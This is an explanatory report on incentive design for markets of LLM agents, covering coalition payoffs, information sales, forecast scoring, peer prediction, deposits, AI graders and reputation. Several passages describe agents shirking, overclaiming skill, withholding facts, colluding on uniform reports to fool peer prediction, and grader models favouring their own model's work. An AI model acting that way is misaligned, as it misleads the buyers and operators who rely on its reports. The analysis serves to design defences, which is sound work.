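Some games have no Nash-stable partition. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives an example with one strong and one weak agent. In money terms, the strong agent earns 85 alone, the weak agent earns 25 alone, and together they earn 63, which they split equally. The weak agent wants to join the strong one because its share would be 31.5, but the strong agent then wants to leave because it earns 85 alone.

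Requiring the strong agent's consent solves the problem, because the strong agent will refuse. Dividing the payment by Shapley value also solves it, because the weak agent would get only 1.5 and have no reason to join. If an operator splits earnings equally because that seems fair, weak providers may follow strong ones from team to team.

### Experiments with AI agents

Guo, Wu and Yiu also ran the main experiment on team formation among language models. They had six agents answer questions on mathematics, facts and logic. Two agents were based on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B. In each round, agents could stay in their team or move. An episode ended when no agent chose to move, or after 30 rounds. They ran 400 episodes in each of six conditions.

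The paper's own prompt, "Coalition-of-Thought", instructed each agent to list the skills in both teams, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate each team's performance and coordination overhead, and then state a preference.

| How agents chose teams | Nash-stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% |
| Answering directly | 41.8% |
| Taking the best immediate share | 52.1% |
| Reasoning step by step (chain-of-thought) | 58.4% |
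| Several chains of thought and a majority vote | 62.7% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% |

With the new prompt, agents also gave the same preference 86% of the time when asked a question again, up from 64% when they answered directly. But with ten agents instead of six, the share of stable outcomes fell to 57.2%.

The 73.2% is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because Guo and colleagues measured it by asking the agents whether they wanted to move. Under the paper's own payoff formula, every agent in a team would gain by leaving. The only Nash-stable outcome is therefore for all six to work alone, yet the average team had 2.1 members. The formula takes the team's best score for each skill, averages these scores, subtracts a coordination cost that rises with team size, and divides the result equally among the members. With the paper's skill scores, an agent working alone gets between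 0.51 and 0.57, while no member of a pair gets more than 0.19, and members of larger teams get even less.

The experiment therefore shows that a structured prompt makes these models' stated preferences more settled, but not that the models find teams a self-interested agent should stay in. The models date from 2024, and the agents had no principals who could profit from misreporting a preference. The 73.2% figure also calls for caution because the paper gives it for a test with six agents, while Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), gives it for a test with 4, 8 and 16.

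Mixed teams answered more accurately than teams built from a single model, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.68 to 0.76. This result doesn't depend on the stability test. A provider may do best to look for partners that use a different model from its own.

Eslami studied how many agents a team should include when each agent has a running cost and duplicated work reduces the team's value. The proposed rule adds the agent that raises the team's value most, and stops when the increase no longer covers that agent's cost. In a simulation with eight artificial agents and 500 tasks, this rule chose 1.96 agents on average and achieved 99.5% of the best possible result, compared with 38.8% when all eight were used.

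The simulation contained no language models, and Eslami acknowledges that its assumptions favour small teams. When some pairs were especially valuable together, the rule achieved as little as 66% of the best possible result, because it adds one agent at a time. In the translation team, T, L and D each earn nothing alone, so a buyer agent using this rule hires nobody and misses the 90. Such a buyer should also try promising pairs.

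Eslami also warns against assuming that the Shapley value is stable. It always lies in the core if returns increase, meaning that an agent never adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one within it. But returns diminish in Eslami's model, so that guarantee does not apply. Suppose two checkers would each earn 50 alone but a total of 60 together. The Shapley value gives each 30, so both would rather work alone. No other division of the 60 would keep them together, because each needs at least 50.

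Eslami leaves open when such games have a non-empty core. By the same sum, the core is empty for the full team if returns diminish, because the members' separate earnings add up to more than the team can earn. The translation team fits neither case. L adds 60 to T alone but only 30 to T and D, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the Shapley value is still in the core.

### Misstated contributions

The Shapley value depends on what groups that never formed would have earned, and somebody has to estimate this. Suppose T and L convince the operator that they could have earned 80 without D, when the true figure is 60. The team still earns 90, but the shares change from 50, 20 and 20 to 53.3, 23.3 and 13.3. T and L each gain 3.3 at D's expense, and no record of the finished job can prove them wrong. (A member might also raise its share by posing as two members, which a later section covers.)

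Eslami lists other ways for a selfish agent to profit, such as exaggerating its confidence to be chosen, sending needless messages to look useful, and withholding information. The last two are a problem for an operator that measures contributions by counting messages, because needless messages raise the count and the count doesn't show what an agent withheld.

VCG is an alternative that, in theory, gives members no reason to lie. It would give each member a profit equal to the amount its presence adds to the total, which is 90 for T, 30 for L and 30 for D. These profits sum to 150, but the team earned 90, so someone would have to add 60 on every job. Eslami also notes that the proof of honesty requires exact values, and leaves open whether estimates would be enough.

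Random checks take less work. Sandholm and colleagues proposed them for agents that share the work of searching for partitions and might hide a good one that pays them badly. Each agent searches its own part and reports the best partition it found. A randomly chosen agent may then search another's part again and collect a fine from that agent if it finds a better partition than the one reported. The higher the fine, the less often anybody has to check. An operator could also check claimed contributions by occasionally running a job without D and fining members whose estimates were far off. This works only if the task takes little work to repeat and the agents can't avoid the fine by abandoning their accounts.

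### Shutting out useful outsiders

Team members care about their own shares, so they may turn away an agent that would raise the team's total earnings. Suppose T and L earn 60 together and split it equally, getting 30 each. If adding D would raise the total to 80, three equal shares would be 26.7 each, so T and L would keep D out and the market would lose the extra 20. If they could pay D 10 instead, T and L would get 35 each and all three would gain. An operator that wants open teams should let them pay newcomers less than an equal share.

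Exclusive contracts can do more damage. If L pays T never to work with anyone else, D can't sell its data to this market, and no rival checker can find a translator. L might pay for such a contract even if D or the rival would be more useful to the firm. The operator can forbid exclusivity beyond the current job, at least for irreplaceable providers.

Mistaken estimates can also exclude outsiders. COALESCE saved very little when its agents never tried unfamiliar contractors, and teams that always choose partners with the best records will have the same problem.

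### Telling a team from a cartel

The characteristic function measures only what a coalition's members earn, so it can't be used to tell a productive team from a cartel. When B stays out of the translation auction, as in the first section, A faces only C and its profit rises from 15 to 30. The extra 15 is counted as value created by A and B together, but it comes from the firm.

The standard model also assumes that a team's earnings don't depend on what outsiders do. This assumption fails when teams compete for the same buyer. The two checkers who would each earn 50 alone can't both do so if there is only one document to check, and the firm should be able to get better terms by making them compete for the job.

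To tell the two apart, the operator has to look at the buyer as well as the members:

| Question | T, L and D | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Could the members have competed for this job? | No, none could do it alone | Yes |
| Does working together raise the total gain, including the buyer's? | Yes | No, it stays at 60 |
| What happens to the buyer? | It can buy work that no member could sell alone | It pays 70 instead of 55 |
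| What does each member get paid for? | Its part of the work | B gets paid for staying out |
| Does the agreement go beyond the joint work? | No | Yes, it decides who bids |

The answers can conflict. Suppose A and B share their glossaries and can then do the translation at a cost of 30, which raises the total gain from 60 to 70. C is now their only competitor, so the price rises to 70 and the firm's share falls from 45 to 30. An operator that looked only at the total gain would approve the team even though it leaves the firm worse off.

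The operator could allow the team on condition that it charges no more than 55. The firm would then keep its 45, and the team would earn 25, still 10 more than A earned alone. But the limit of 55 comes from B's bid, which B no longer has any reason to reveal. Earlier bids are the best evidence of it, so the operator needs to keep them, and it will have little evidence when the providers are new.

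How much a team can raise the price also depends on which other bidders remain. If another provider could do the job for 56, A and B could raise the price by only 1, even if teaming up added nothing useful. An operator could therefore automatically approve teams whose members have different skills, and examine teams of rivals more closely when few other bidders remain.

When rivals want to form a team, the operator should ask whether a looser arrangement would give the same benefit. For example, A and B can share glossaries and still bid separately. If they want to bid jointly, or to charge a fee to any member that bids alone, they should have to show why the work requires it. A provider that joins several teams bidding for the same job should also have to justify this, because it can pass one team's prices to another. A later section covers how agents come to fix prices without forming a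 team.

Competition law has its own tests, which differ between countries, and approval by a marketplace doesn't protect a team from them.

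## Buying information that cannot be inspected first

Suppose D, the data provider from the translation team, sells directly to the firm and offers it a list of legal terms that the court has recently rejected. The list is worth 30 to the firm if the firm's document uses any of those terms, and nothing otherwise. The firm's buyer agent can't tell which without reading the list, but once the agent has read it, the firm no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this disclosure problem in 1962.

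If D keeps the list hidden, the firm will pay only what an average list is worth. If half of all such lists are useful, the firm will pay at most 15, and a provider that spent 20 compiling a good list will leave the market. As good lists disappear, the average value falls, and the price falls with it.

Information is also easy to copy. Suppose the list costs D 100 to compile and ten firms would each pay 15 for it, giving D a profit of 50. The first buyer can resell its copy to the other nine for 5 each, so D earns only 15 and has no reason to compile the list. A contract can forbid resale, but to enforce it D would have to find out about every later use of the list.

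### Inspecting and forgetting

A person can't reliably promise to forget a list, but an operator can erase what a piece of software has read. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated marketplace on this idea, the Information Bazaar. They presented it at a conference that October as *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models*. It works like this:

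1. A buyer agent posts a question and the most it can spend.
2. Vendor agents search their documents and send quotes. Each quote contains the full passage and a price.
3. The buyer agent narrows the quotes down to three, reads them, and decides which to buy, if any.
4. The software erases the rejected passages from the agent's memory. The agent can use what it bought to ask follow-up questions.
5. The agent answers its principal using only the passages it bought.

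The vendors sold passages from 725 research papers, and each question came with a "gold" passage known to answer it. When agents could read the passages instead of just the titles, they bought only the gold passage 18.3% more often with Llama 2, 17.2% more often with GPT-4, and 4.8% more often with GPT-3.5. Inspection also improved the answers. With it, Llama 2's answers kept getting better as it spent beyond about 50 credits, the point where their quality levelled off without inspection.

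GPT-3.5 agents often bought two passages with the same content in different words, until the researchers told the model to stage a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. All three models are long out of date. A more lasting limitation is that the simulator enforced the forgetting and the vendors sold genuine papers at fixed prices. In a real marketplace, D needs proof that the firm hasn't kept a copy, and the firm needs some protection against a made-up list.

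### Proving that the agent forgot

The usual proposal is a trusted execution environment, which is part of a computer's hardware that hides the code and data inside it even from the computer's owner. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed proof of which program is running. Before sending any information, the seller can use the attestation to check that the program deletes whatever isn't sold.

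*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) puts agents for both sides in such an environment. If the agents agree, the program releases the information to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If they don't, it deletes everything. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the buyer's investment, but only 40 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and earns 40. In the secure environment, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor receives 70 and the buyer keeps 30.

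This assumes that the agents bargain correctly, so Stephenson and colleagues also modelled random payment errors. A budget cap limits overpayment, and the seller's agent rejects offers that are too low. In their example, the cap let the buyer tolerate errors up to 50% larger and still profit.

The buyer may also want the seller to forget the information after the sale. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) suggests this as a way to stop the seller reselling it to a rival. Forgetting would do little in D's case, because D's principal presumably has the list on its own computers. The paper also suggests limiting a buyer to a single use of the information, which is then deleted.

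SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech broke hardware protections from Intel and AMD by placing a device between the processor and the memory. They could extract the keys that sign attestations. With those keys, an attacker can run AI software without the protection it is supposed to have. The attack requires physical access, so neither the buyer nor the seller should own the machine they use. Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing a secret among machines from several providers, so that breaking into one isn't enough to reveal it. They also propose that the seller disclose only part of a secret if it is worth more than the protection can safely cover.

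Deletion also has to cover more than the agent's memory. *MNC* (2026) points out that messages between agents, instructions to tools, and logs can contain information that doesn't appear in the final answer. If the buyer agent looks up D's terms in an outside dictionary, the dictionary's operator sees them. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) gives the same warning about agents' outside communications. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveyed the available hardware and found no established system that protects an agent's work from end to end.

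Even in a perfectly secure environment, the seller's agent has to judge that disclosure is safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to sell ten inventions under four conditions, in 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much each seller disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the prompt told the seller's agent | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
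| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
| The environment is secure, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It is secure, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is secure, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation, but they reacted very differently to a successful one. Compared with a bare claim of security, a successful attestation raised disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lowered it from 0.57 to 0.16 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

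None of these environments was secure, and the attestations were fake. A dishonest buyer could get more information from many sellers' agents just by claiming that the conversation was private. Ordinary software should check the attestation, and the seller's agent shouldn't receive the secret until the attestation passes.

### What a refusal gives away

The forum post *reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback* points out that whenever a buyer agent's purchase decision depends on the content of the information, the decision can reveal that information even after the agent has forgotten it.

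Suppose the firm wants to know whether the court has rejected one particular clause, and D charges 12 for the answer. A "yes" is worth 30 because the firm can then change the clause, while a "no" is worth nothing because the firm was going to use the clause anyway. If the agent buys only when the answer is "yes", the firm can infer a "no" from the agent's refusal to buy, and D gets nothing for it. With ten such decisions, a buyer could in principle distinguish 1,024 possibilities without buying the underlying information.

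D can charge a small fee for each inspection, whether or not the agent buys. The firm is again paying before it knows what it will get, but it risks 1 or 2 instead of 12. The post suggests that the leak matters less for ideas than for answers. If an agent declines to buy a business plan, its principal learns very little about what the plan contained.

D could also avoid disclosure by using a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it. Stephenson and colleagues see two drawbacks. First, the buyer has to know what to ask the seller to prove. For example, D might prove that its list contains 500 rejected terms, and the firm might discover after paying that they all come from a different court. Second, the proof itself can reveal something valuable, because rivals who learn that a problem has a solution know that it is worth working on.

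### True but one-sided information

What the seller leaves out can mislead even a buyer agent that reads everything on offer. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of an event whose probability is 10% at first, 40% given one fact, and 20% given that fact and another, so a buyer who sees only the first fact overestimates the probability.

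Suppose the event is the court rejecting the firm's document, which would cost the firm 100. Rewriting a risky clause costs 15 and removes the risk. At a 10% risk of rejection, the expected loss is only 10, so the firm leaves the clause alone. D then offers a ruling against a similar clause. The ruling alone raises the firm's estimate of the risk to 40%, so rewriting appears to save 25. But D also knows that an appeal has narrowed the ruling, which puts the risk at 20% and the saving at only 5. D can charge up to 25 for the ruling alone but only 5 for both facts, so it has a reason not to mention the appeal.

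Their remedy is to let other providers sell information about D's offer while the buyer agent is still considering it. If D asks 20 for the ruling, a rival that reveals the appeal for 3 saves the firm from a bad purchase. The agent can inspect the rival's offer in the same way, and so on to a fixed depth. It must also keep everything it buys for the final decision. Otherwise it might use the appeal to judge D's offer but no longer have that information when deciding whether to rewrite the clause.

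A rational buyer who hasn't yet seen the offers would provably prefer this protocol to any other with the same rules about paying for information. The protocol doesn't help if nobody else knows about the appeal, and each extra layer uses more tokens.

Secure hardware does not show whether the ruling exists either. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) argues that verifying a claim reduces suspicion only about that claim. An attestation can prove that D's program ran as promised, even if D filled it with invented rulings.

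### Paying for forecasts by their accuracy

If the truth eventually comes out, the buyer can make the payment depend on it. Suppose the firm asks a forecasting agent how likely the court is to accept the document. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures the error of the forecast as:

loss = (reported probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the court accepts and 0 if it doesn't. Here is what an agent that believes the chance is 0.7 can expect:

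| Report | Loss if accepted | Loss if rejected | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

An agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting its true belief, whatever that belief is. If the agent believes p and reports r, its expected loss is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The report affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

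Simpler rules often aren't proper. Suppose the firm pays the agent the probability it gave to whatever happened. If the agent believes an event has a probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns it 0.58 on average, while reporting 1.0 earns it 0.70, so it will claim to be certain.

A proper scoring rule rewards honest reports but may pay too little to justify research. Suppose everybody knows that the court accepts 70% of such documents. By spending 5 on research, the agent could learn whether the chance for this document is 0.9 or 0.5, which are equally likely. Its expected loss would then fall from 0.21 to 0.17. If the firm pays 20 × (1 − loss), the research adds only 0.8 to the agent's expected pay, so the agent skips it and reports the 70% that everybody already knew.

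The multiplier must be at least 125 to cover the cost of research. If the firm sets the payment at 125 × (0.21 − loss), an agent that does no research earns zero on average, so the firm avoids paying for common knowledge. But an agent that honestly reports 0.9 owes the firm 75 if the court rejects the document. The rule works only if the agent can pay, so the firm usually has to take a deposit.

The reward for honesty can also be smaller than the reward for lying. When the multiplier is 20, exaggerating from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the agent's expected payment by 0.8, so anybody who gains more than that from a high forecast can afford to bribe the agent. A prize for the most accurate forecaster also undermines the rule's incentive for honesty, because a bold forecast may have a better chance of winning than an honest one. An agent that can influence the event may do so to make its forecast come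 true.

### When nobody learns the answer

Sometimes the firm never learns whether a report was correct. For example, if no expert examines a translation, the firm has no outcome to compare with a checker's report on its quality. The firm can instead hire two checkers and compare their reports with each other.

Paying two checkers to agree doesn't work when faults are rare. Suppose 90% of translations are good, and each checker independently judges correctly 80% of the time. When one checker finds a fault, there is still a 62% chance that the other will say "good", so the first is more likely to get paid if it says "good" too.

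Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, uses each checker's report to forecast the other's, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. If a checker reports "faulty", the operator forecasts a 62% chance that the other will report "good". If it reports "good", the forecast is 78%. A checker that has found a fault expects a Brier loss of 0.237 if it reports the fault and 0.265 if it hides it. Honesty is therefore the best choice if the other checker is honest and the operator knows the two percentages.

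But the checkers can do better without reading the translation. If both always say "good", each has a loss of 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 if both are honest. They don't need to discuss it, because "good" is the obvious answer to settle on.

An operator with many translations to check can remove this reward by paying checkers for how often their reports agree on the same translation, minus how often their reports on different translations agree. Checkers that always say "good" agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. Honest checkers agree 68% of the time on the same translation and 61.5% across different ones, so they earn the difference of 6.5 points.

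This doesn't solve the problem of checkers that share a model. Suppose both tend to mistake long sentences for bad translation and so mark 26% of the documents as faulty. Their marks always match on the same document and match 61.5% of the time on different documents, so they earn the difference, 38.5 points. Neither checker is lying, but they earn about six times what honest, independent checkers earn, even though sentence length doesn't indicate quality. Agents that share a model can coincide in very specific ways. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents built on one model gave their branch of a software project exactly the same name.

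The operator should therefore choose checkers built on different models. It can also have a lawyer examine a random sample of the translations and score the checkers against the lawyer's findings. The checkers must not know which translations the lawyer will examine.

### Weighing reports from several sources

Anthropic also tested how well its Claude models judge reports from others. In one experiment, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see, using partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered, and nobody warned the listener that any scout might be unreliable. The listener could still catch the liar because false reports eventually contradicted honest ones.

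In another, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and together these would have pointed to the right one. Anthropic ran 400 of these discussions per model.

| | Claude Mythos 5 | Other Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct routes despite the lying scout | About 85% | As low as 62% (Sonnet models) |
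| Groups with a majority for the better option | About 85% | 17–36% |
| One agent given all the facts | Near 100% | Near 100% |

If the four agents had voted by coin toss, the better option would have won a majority 31% of the time. Most of the models therefore gained little or nothing from the discussion. They used the facts well when one agent had them all, but groups either didn't bring up the decisive facts or gave them too little weight.

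More suspicious agents are more likely to catch the lying scout, but also more likely to dismiss the one colleague who knows something important. Anthropic concludes that trust has to depend on the source and the situation.

The results suggest that a firm buying information should pay for some overlap between providers. If it buys each fact from only one provider, no report can contradict another, and even a perfect listener can't spot a lie. The firm should also ask providers for facts and sources instead of verdicts, and have one agent decide using everything they report, because a vote among the providers would discard whatever only one of them knows.

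Real sellers will be harder to catch than the scripted scout, which kept lying at the same rate after being contradicted. A seller could report honestly on ten small questions and lie only on the eleventh, when the firm has 10,000 at stake. The firm would need a second source for that question, however good the seller's record looked.

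## Getting providers to report skill and quality honestly

Suppose provider U joins the translation auction. U runs a cheap model, so the job costs it 20, but only 30% of its translations are good enough for the court, compared with 95% for A, B and C. Under the second-price rule, U bids its true cost of 20, wins, and receives A's bid of 40.

If a faulty translation costs the firm 50, as before, the firm's expected result is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 − 40, a loss of 45. Hiring A at 55 would have given it an expected gain of 37.5. Nobody lied about a cost, but the proof that honesty is safe in a second-price auction covers only the providers' bids, which don't include skill.

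### Hidden skill and hidden effort

Adverse selection is the harm that hidden information causes before a contract. It drove good lists out of the market in the previous section, and it can drive out skilled providers in the same way. The economist George Akerlof described it in 1970 using the example of bad used cars, or "lemons". *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies the idea to A2A. An agent card lists an agent's skills but has no field for its success rate, so A and U can publish the same card.

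Suppose the market consists of A, B, C and two agents like U, and the firm can't tell them apart. Allowing for failures, a skilled provider's work is worth 92.5 to the firm on average, and U's is worth −5. The average over all five is 53.5, so the firm won't pay more than that. B and C, whose costs are 55 and 70, leave. The average over the remaining three is 27.5, so A leaves too. Only the two agents like U remain, so the firm does best to hire nobody.

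Moral hazard is hidden behaviour after the contract. A could win the job and then skip its final check, which saves it 15 and lowers its chance of success from 95% to 60%. It could also switch to a weaker model without changing its card. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes an ongoing debate about whether AI agents shirk, and suggests that they might do so to save computing costs. Even if the agent has no tendency to shirk, the decision could come from its principal, which pays for the computing and can choose the model.

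### Lying and overconfidence

A provider might claim a 95% success rate because its principal wants the job, or because the provider believes it. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of completing a computer task from its description alone. Every model was too optimistic. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the overestimates rose to 15 and 41 points.

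Experience only partly corrects models' overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports an experiment in which models could accept or decline contracts. After failing half their tasks, they still predicted success more than half the time. Their decisions were consistent with these predictions, so they chose sensibly given their inflated estimates of success.

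Penalties can deter agents that lie about their skill but may not deter agents that overestimate it. If a faulty translation carries a fine of 100, a liar that knows its chance of success is 30% expects to pay 70 and declines the job. An agent that wrongly believes its chance is 95% expects to pay 5 and takes it.

### Paying for results

The firm can choose to pay only if the translation passes a check. A provider with cost c and chance of success p then breaks even on average at a price of c/p. In a second-price auction, A therefore bids 42.1, B bids 57.9, U bids 66.7 and C bids 73.7. U's low skill now raises its bid. A wins and receives 57.9 if its translation passes.

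But a provider that fails loses only its unpaid work, while the firm loses 50. An agent with a cost of 5 and a 15% chance of success would bid 33.3 and beat A, and the firm would lose about 34 on average.

Ryan Porter, Amir Ronen, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz published a rule in 2008 that makes the winner bear the full result. Each provider reports its cost and its chance of success, and the operator ranks them by expected total gain:

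| Provider | Cost | Chance of success | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 95% | 52.5 |
| B | 55 | 95% | 37.5 |
| C | 70 | 95% | 22.5 |
| U | 20 | 30% | −25 |

The winner receives what its work turns out to be worth to the firm, minus the runner-up's expected total gain. A therefore receives 62.5 for a good translation and pays 87.5 for a faulty one, and the firm keeps 37.5 either way. A receives 55 on average, the same as in the ordinary second-price auction.

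If U claims a 95% chance of a good translation, it wins the job, but it receives 47.5 if the translation is good and pays 102.5 if it is faulty. After its costs, U loses 77.5 on average. The rule also deters A from skipping its final check, because skipping it would save 15 but reduce A's expected payment by 52.5.

The rule works only if somebody can verify the outcome, the firm reports its value and damage honestly, and providers can pay 87.5. An overconfident U would still bid, but its principal, rather than the firm, would bear the loss.

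### Tests before admission

The operator can also test providers before they join. Suppose it sets ten translations whose faults it already knows and admits anyone who gets at least eight right. A passes 99% of the time and U 0.2%. The test is much worse at separating similar providers, since a provider that gets 75% of translations right passes more than half the time.

The test tasks must stay secret, and the model that passes must be the one that later does the work. Mittal suggests that test results expire after a set time or whenever the provider changes its model. But the operator may not learn of the change, so it should also mix test tasks in with the real ones.

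Testing costs less if an outside examiner does it once on behalf of all buyers. Mittal proposes that examiners publish a signed record that others can reproduce, and post a bond that they lose if a repeat test shows they inflated a score. This catches invented results, but an examiner can still make a provider look better by picking easy tasks.

### What a proof proves

Hardware can produce an attestation, as the previous section explained. Xie uses a model of pricing to distinguish proof that a signal is real from proof that an agent followed a rule.

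Suppose A's pricing agent promises to leave the buyer a quarter of the value. It estimates that the translation is worth 100 to the firm, so it asks for 75. The firm's agent also insists on keeping a quarter, but it estimates the value at 80, so it will pay at most 60. The two agents don't reach a deal, even though both apply the same rule.

- Proof of the signal shows that A's agent really did arrive at an estimate of 100 from the data it declared.
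- Proof of execution shows that A's agent really did apply the promised rule to that estimate.

If the filing deadline has passed and the translation is worth only 20, the price is far too high even though both proofs are still valid. Likewise, a signed record can prove that U scored 91% on a test, but the translation U delivers may still be faulty.

Proof of a high estimate may persuade a buyer to accept a high price, while proof of execution protects the buyer from being charged a price that the promised rule doesn't allow. Xie concludes that sellers may supply too little proof when it mainly saves buyers the work of checking, and too much when it mainly justifies higher prices. The paper is purely theoretical.

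### An auction on corrected confidence

An auction that picks the most confident agent tends to pick an overconfident one. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, correct the statements before using them. Their system works like this:

1. A planner splits a question into steps.
2. Each candidate model states how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that it can do a step.
3. A calibrator, trained on public benchmarks with known answers, adjusts the statement. If a model says 0.9 on the kind of task it gets right 60% of the time, the calibrator should turn this into about 0.6.
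4. The auction subtracts a penalty for cost and speed, and the model with the highest score does the step.

They compared Agora with single models and with other ways of choosing between the same two models. These included FrugalGPT, which asks cheaper models first, and AdaptiveLLM, a trained router. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except for SPIQA, where it shows the percentage of answers that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

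| Benchmark | Best single model | Best rival method | Auction, stated confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam in many subjects) | 68.1 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 45.4 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions on scientific papers) | 48.2 | 45.6 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
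| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 54.6 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

With uncorrected confidence, the auction did worse than the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. The gains from correction are less certain than they appear in the table. AIME has only 30 problems, so 3.8 points is about one problem. On MMLU-Pro, the calibrator kept learning from the true answers during the test. Without those answers, the score was 70.7, compared with 70.0 for planning alone.

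Agora makes no payments, so the models had nothing to gain by exaggerating. A calibrator with enough feedback could also correct a provider that always exaggerates by the same amount. It would help much less against a provider that lies only when the stakes are high, like the seller at the end of the previous section.

### Deposits and audits

Where money is at stake, the operator can take a deposit and check some of the work. Under Mittal's condition for honest advertising, keeping up a false claim must cost more than it earns. Suppose an unskilled provider gains 15 per job by overclaiming, and the operator audits one job in ten. A cheat loses its deposit one time in ten, so the deposit must be at least 15 / 0.1 = 150 for cheating not to pay. That is nearly three times the price of the translation. If the operator audits half the jobs, 30 is enough.

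Deposits are costly for honest providers too, because they tie up money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes this cost in its model and notes that it makes honest work less attractive. The operator can reduce the cost by paying interest on deposits.

The figure of 150 also assumes that an audit always detects an overclaim. In practice, the auditor judges a translation and sometimes makes mistakes, and U sometimes produces a good translation and A a faulty one. The table shows how much a provider must forfeit after a failed audit for U to gain nothing from overclaiming, and what this costs A.

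| The audit | U fails | A fails | Forfeit needed | A's average loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every overclaim | 100% | 0% | 150 | 0 |
| Judges every translation correctly | 70% | 5% | 214 | 1.1 |
| Misses 20% of faulty work, rejects 5% of good work | 57.5% | 8.75% | 261 | 2.3 |
| Misses 20% of faulty work, rejects 20% of good work | 62% | 23% | 242 | 5.6 |

In the last row, A loses more than a third of its usual profit of 15 despite doing nothing wrong. It will add the loss to its bids, so buyers will pay for the bad audits.

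The operator can require a second audit to confirm each failure. With the auditor from the third row, this halves A's average loss to 1.1, but the forfeit rises to 334 because more of U's faulty work passes. The second audit also works only if the two auditors make independent mistakes.

### When one AI model grades another

Hiring a lawyer for every audit would be expensive, so operators will want to use AI models instead. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard that holds the buyer's payment until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work. The standard does not ensure that the evaluator judges well.

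In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that AI graders could favour longer answers, or answers shown in a particular position. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models tended to prefer their own writing. Both studies tested models that are now obsolete, but an operator should check new graders for the same biases.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed four models two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features added. When the false listing had just one invented feature, each model chose it at least 80% of the time. The models were acting as buyers and could not check the claims. A grader that sees only a provider's account of its own work is in much the same position.

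An operator can correct for a grader's average mistakes by testing it on work whose faults are already known. Suppose the grader misses 20% of faulty translations and rejects 5% of good ones. If it rejects 57.5% of U's work, U's true failure rate is (0.575 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05), or 70%. The operator can therefore measure a provider fairly well over many jobs, even though the grader's individual verdicts are unreliable.

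This calculation assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes with every provider. Suppose U runs on the same model as the grader, and the grader catches only 40% of U's faults. U's failure rate then appears to be 33%, less than half the true rate. The operator should hide the provider's identity, use a grader built on a different model, and measure the grader's error rates separately for each model it grades.

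### Reputation

Reputation can replace part of the deposit. If U would lose an account that was going to earn it 10 on each of the next 15 jobs, it risks the same 150 without putting down any money. (This assumes that U can't simply return under a new name, which a later section covers.)

Gatta and colleagues model reputation as a score plus a measure of how much evidence supports it, so five good ratings count for less than 500. A better reputation brings more business, so an agent that cheats has more future profit to lose, but it can also steal more of its clients' money. Suppose an agent could steal 800 from its clients or earn a fee of 50 by working honestly. It will stay honest only if its reputation is worth at least 750 in future profit. If it would also lose a deposit of 600, its reputation needs to be worth only 150. Deposits should therefore grow with the amount an agent handles.

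Yang and colleagues studied reputation when the operator never learns whether a claim is true and sees only complaints. Some misled buyers never complain, and some satisfied ones complain by mistake. Their rule, CARP, lowers a seller's reputation in each round by:

strength × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

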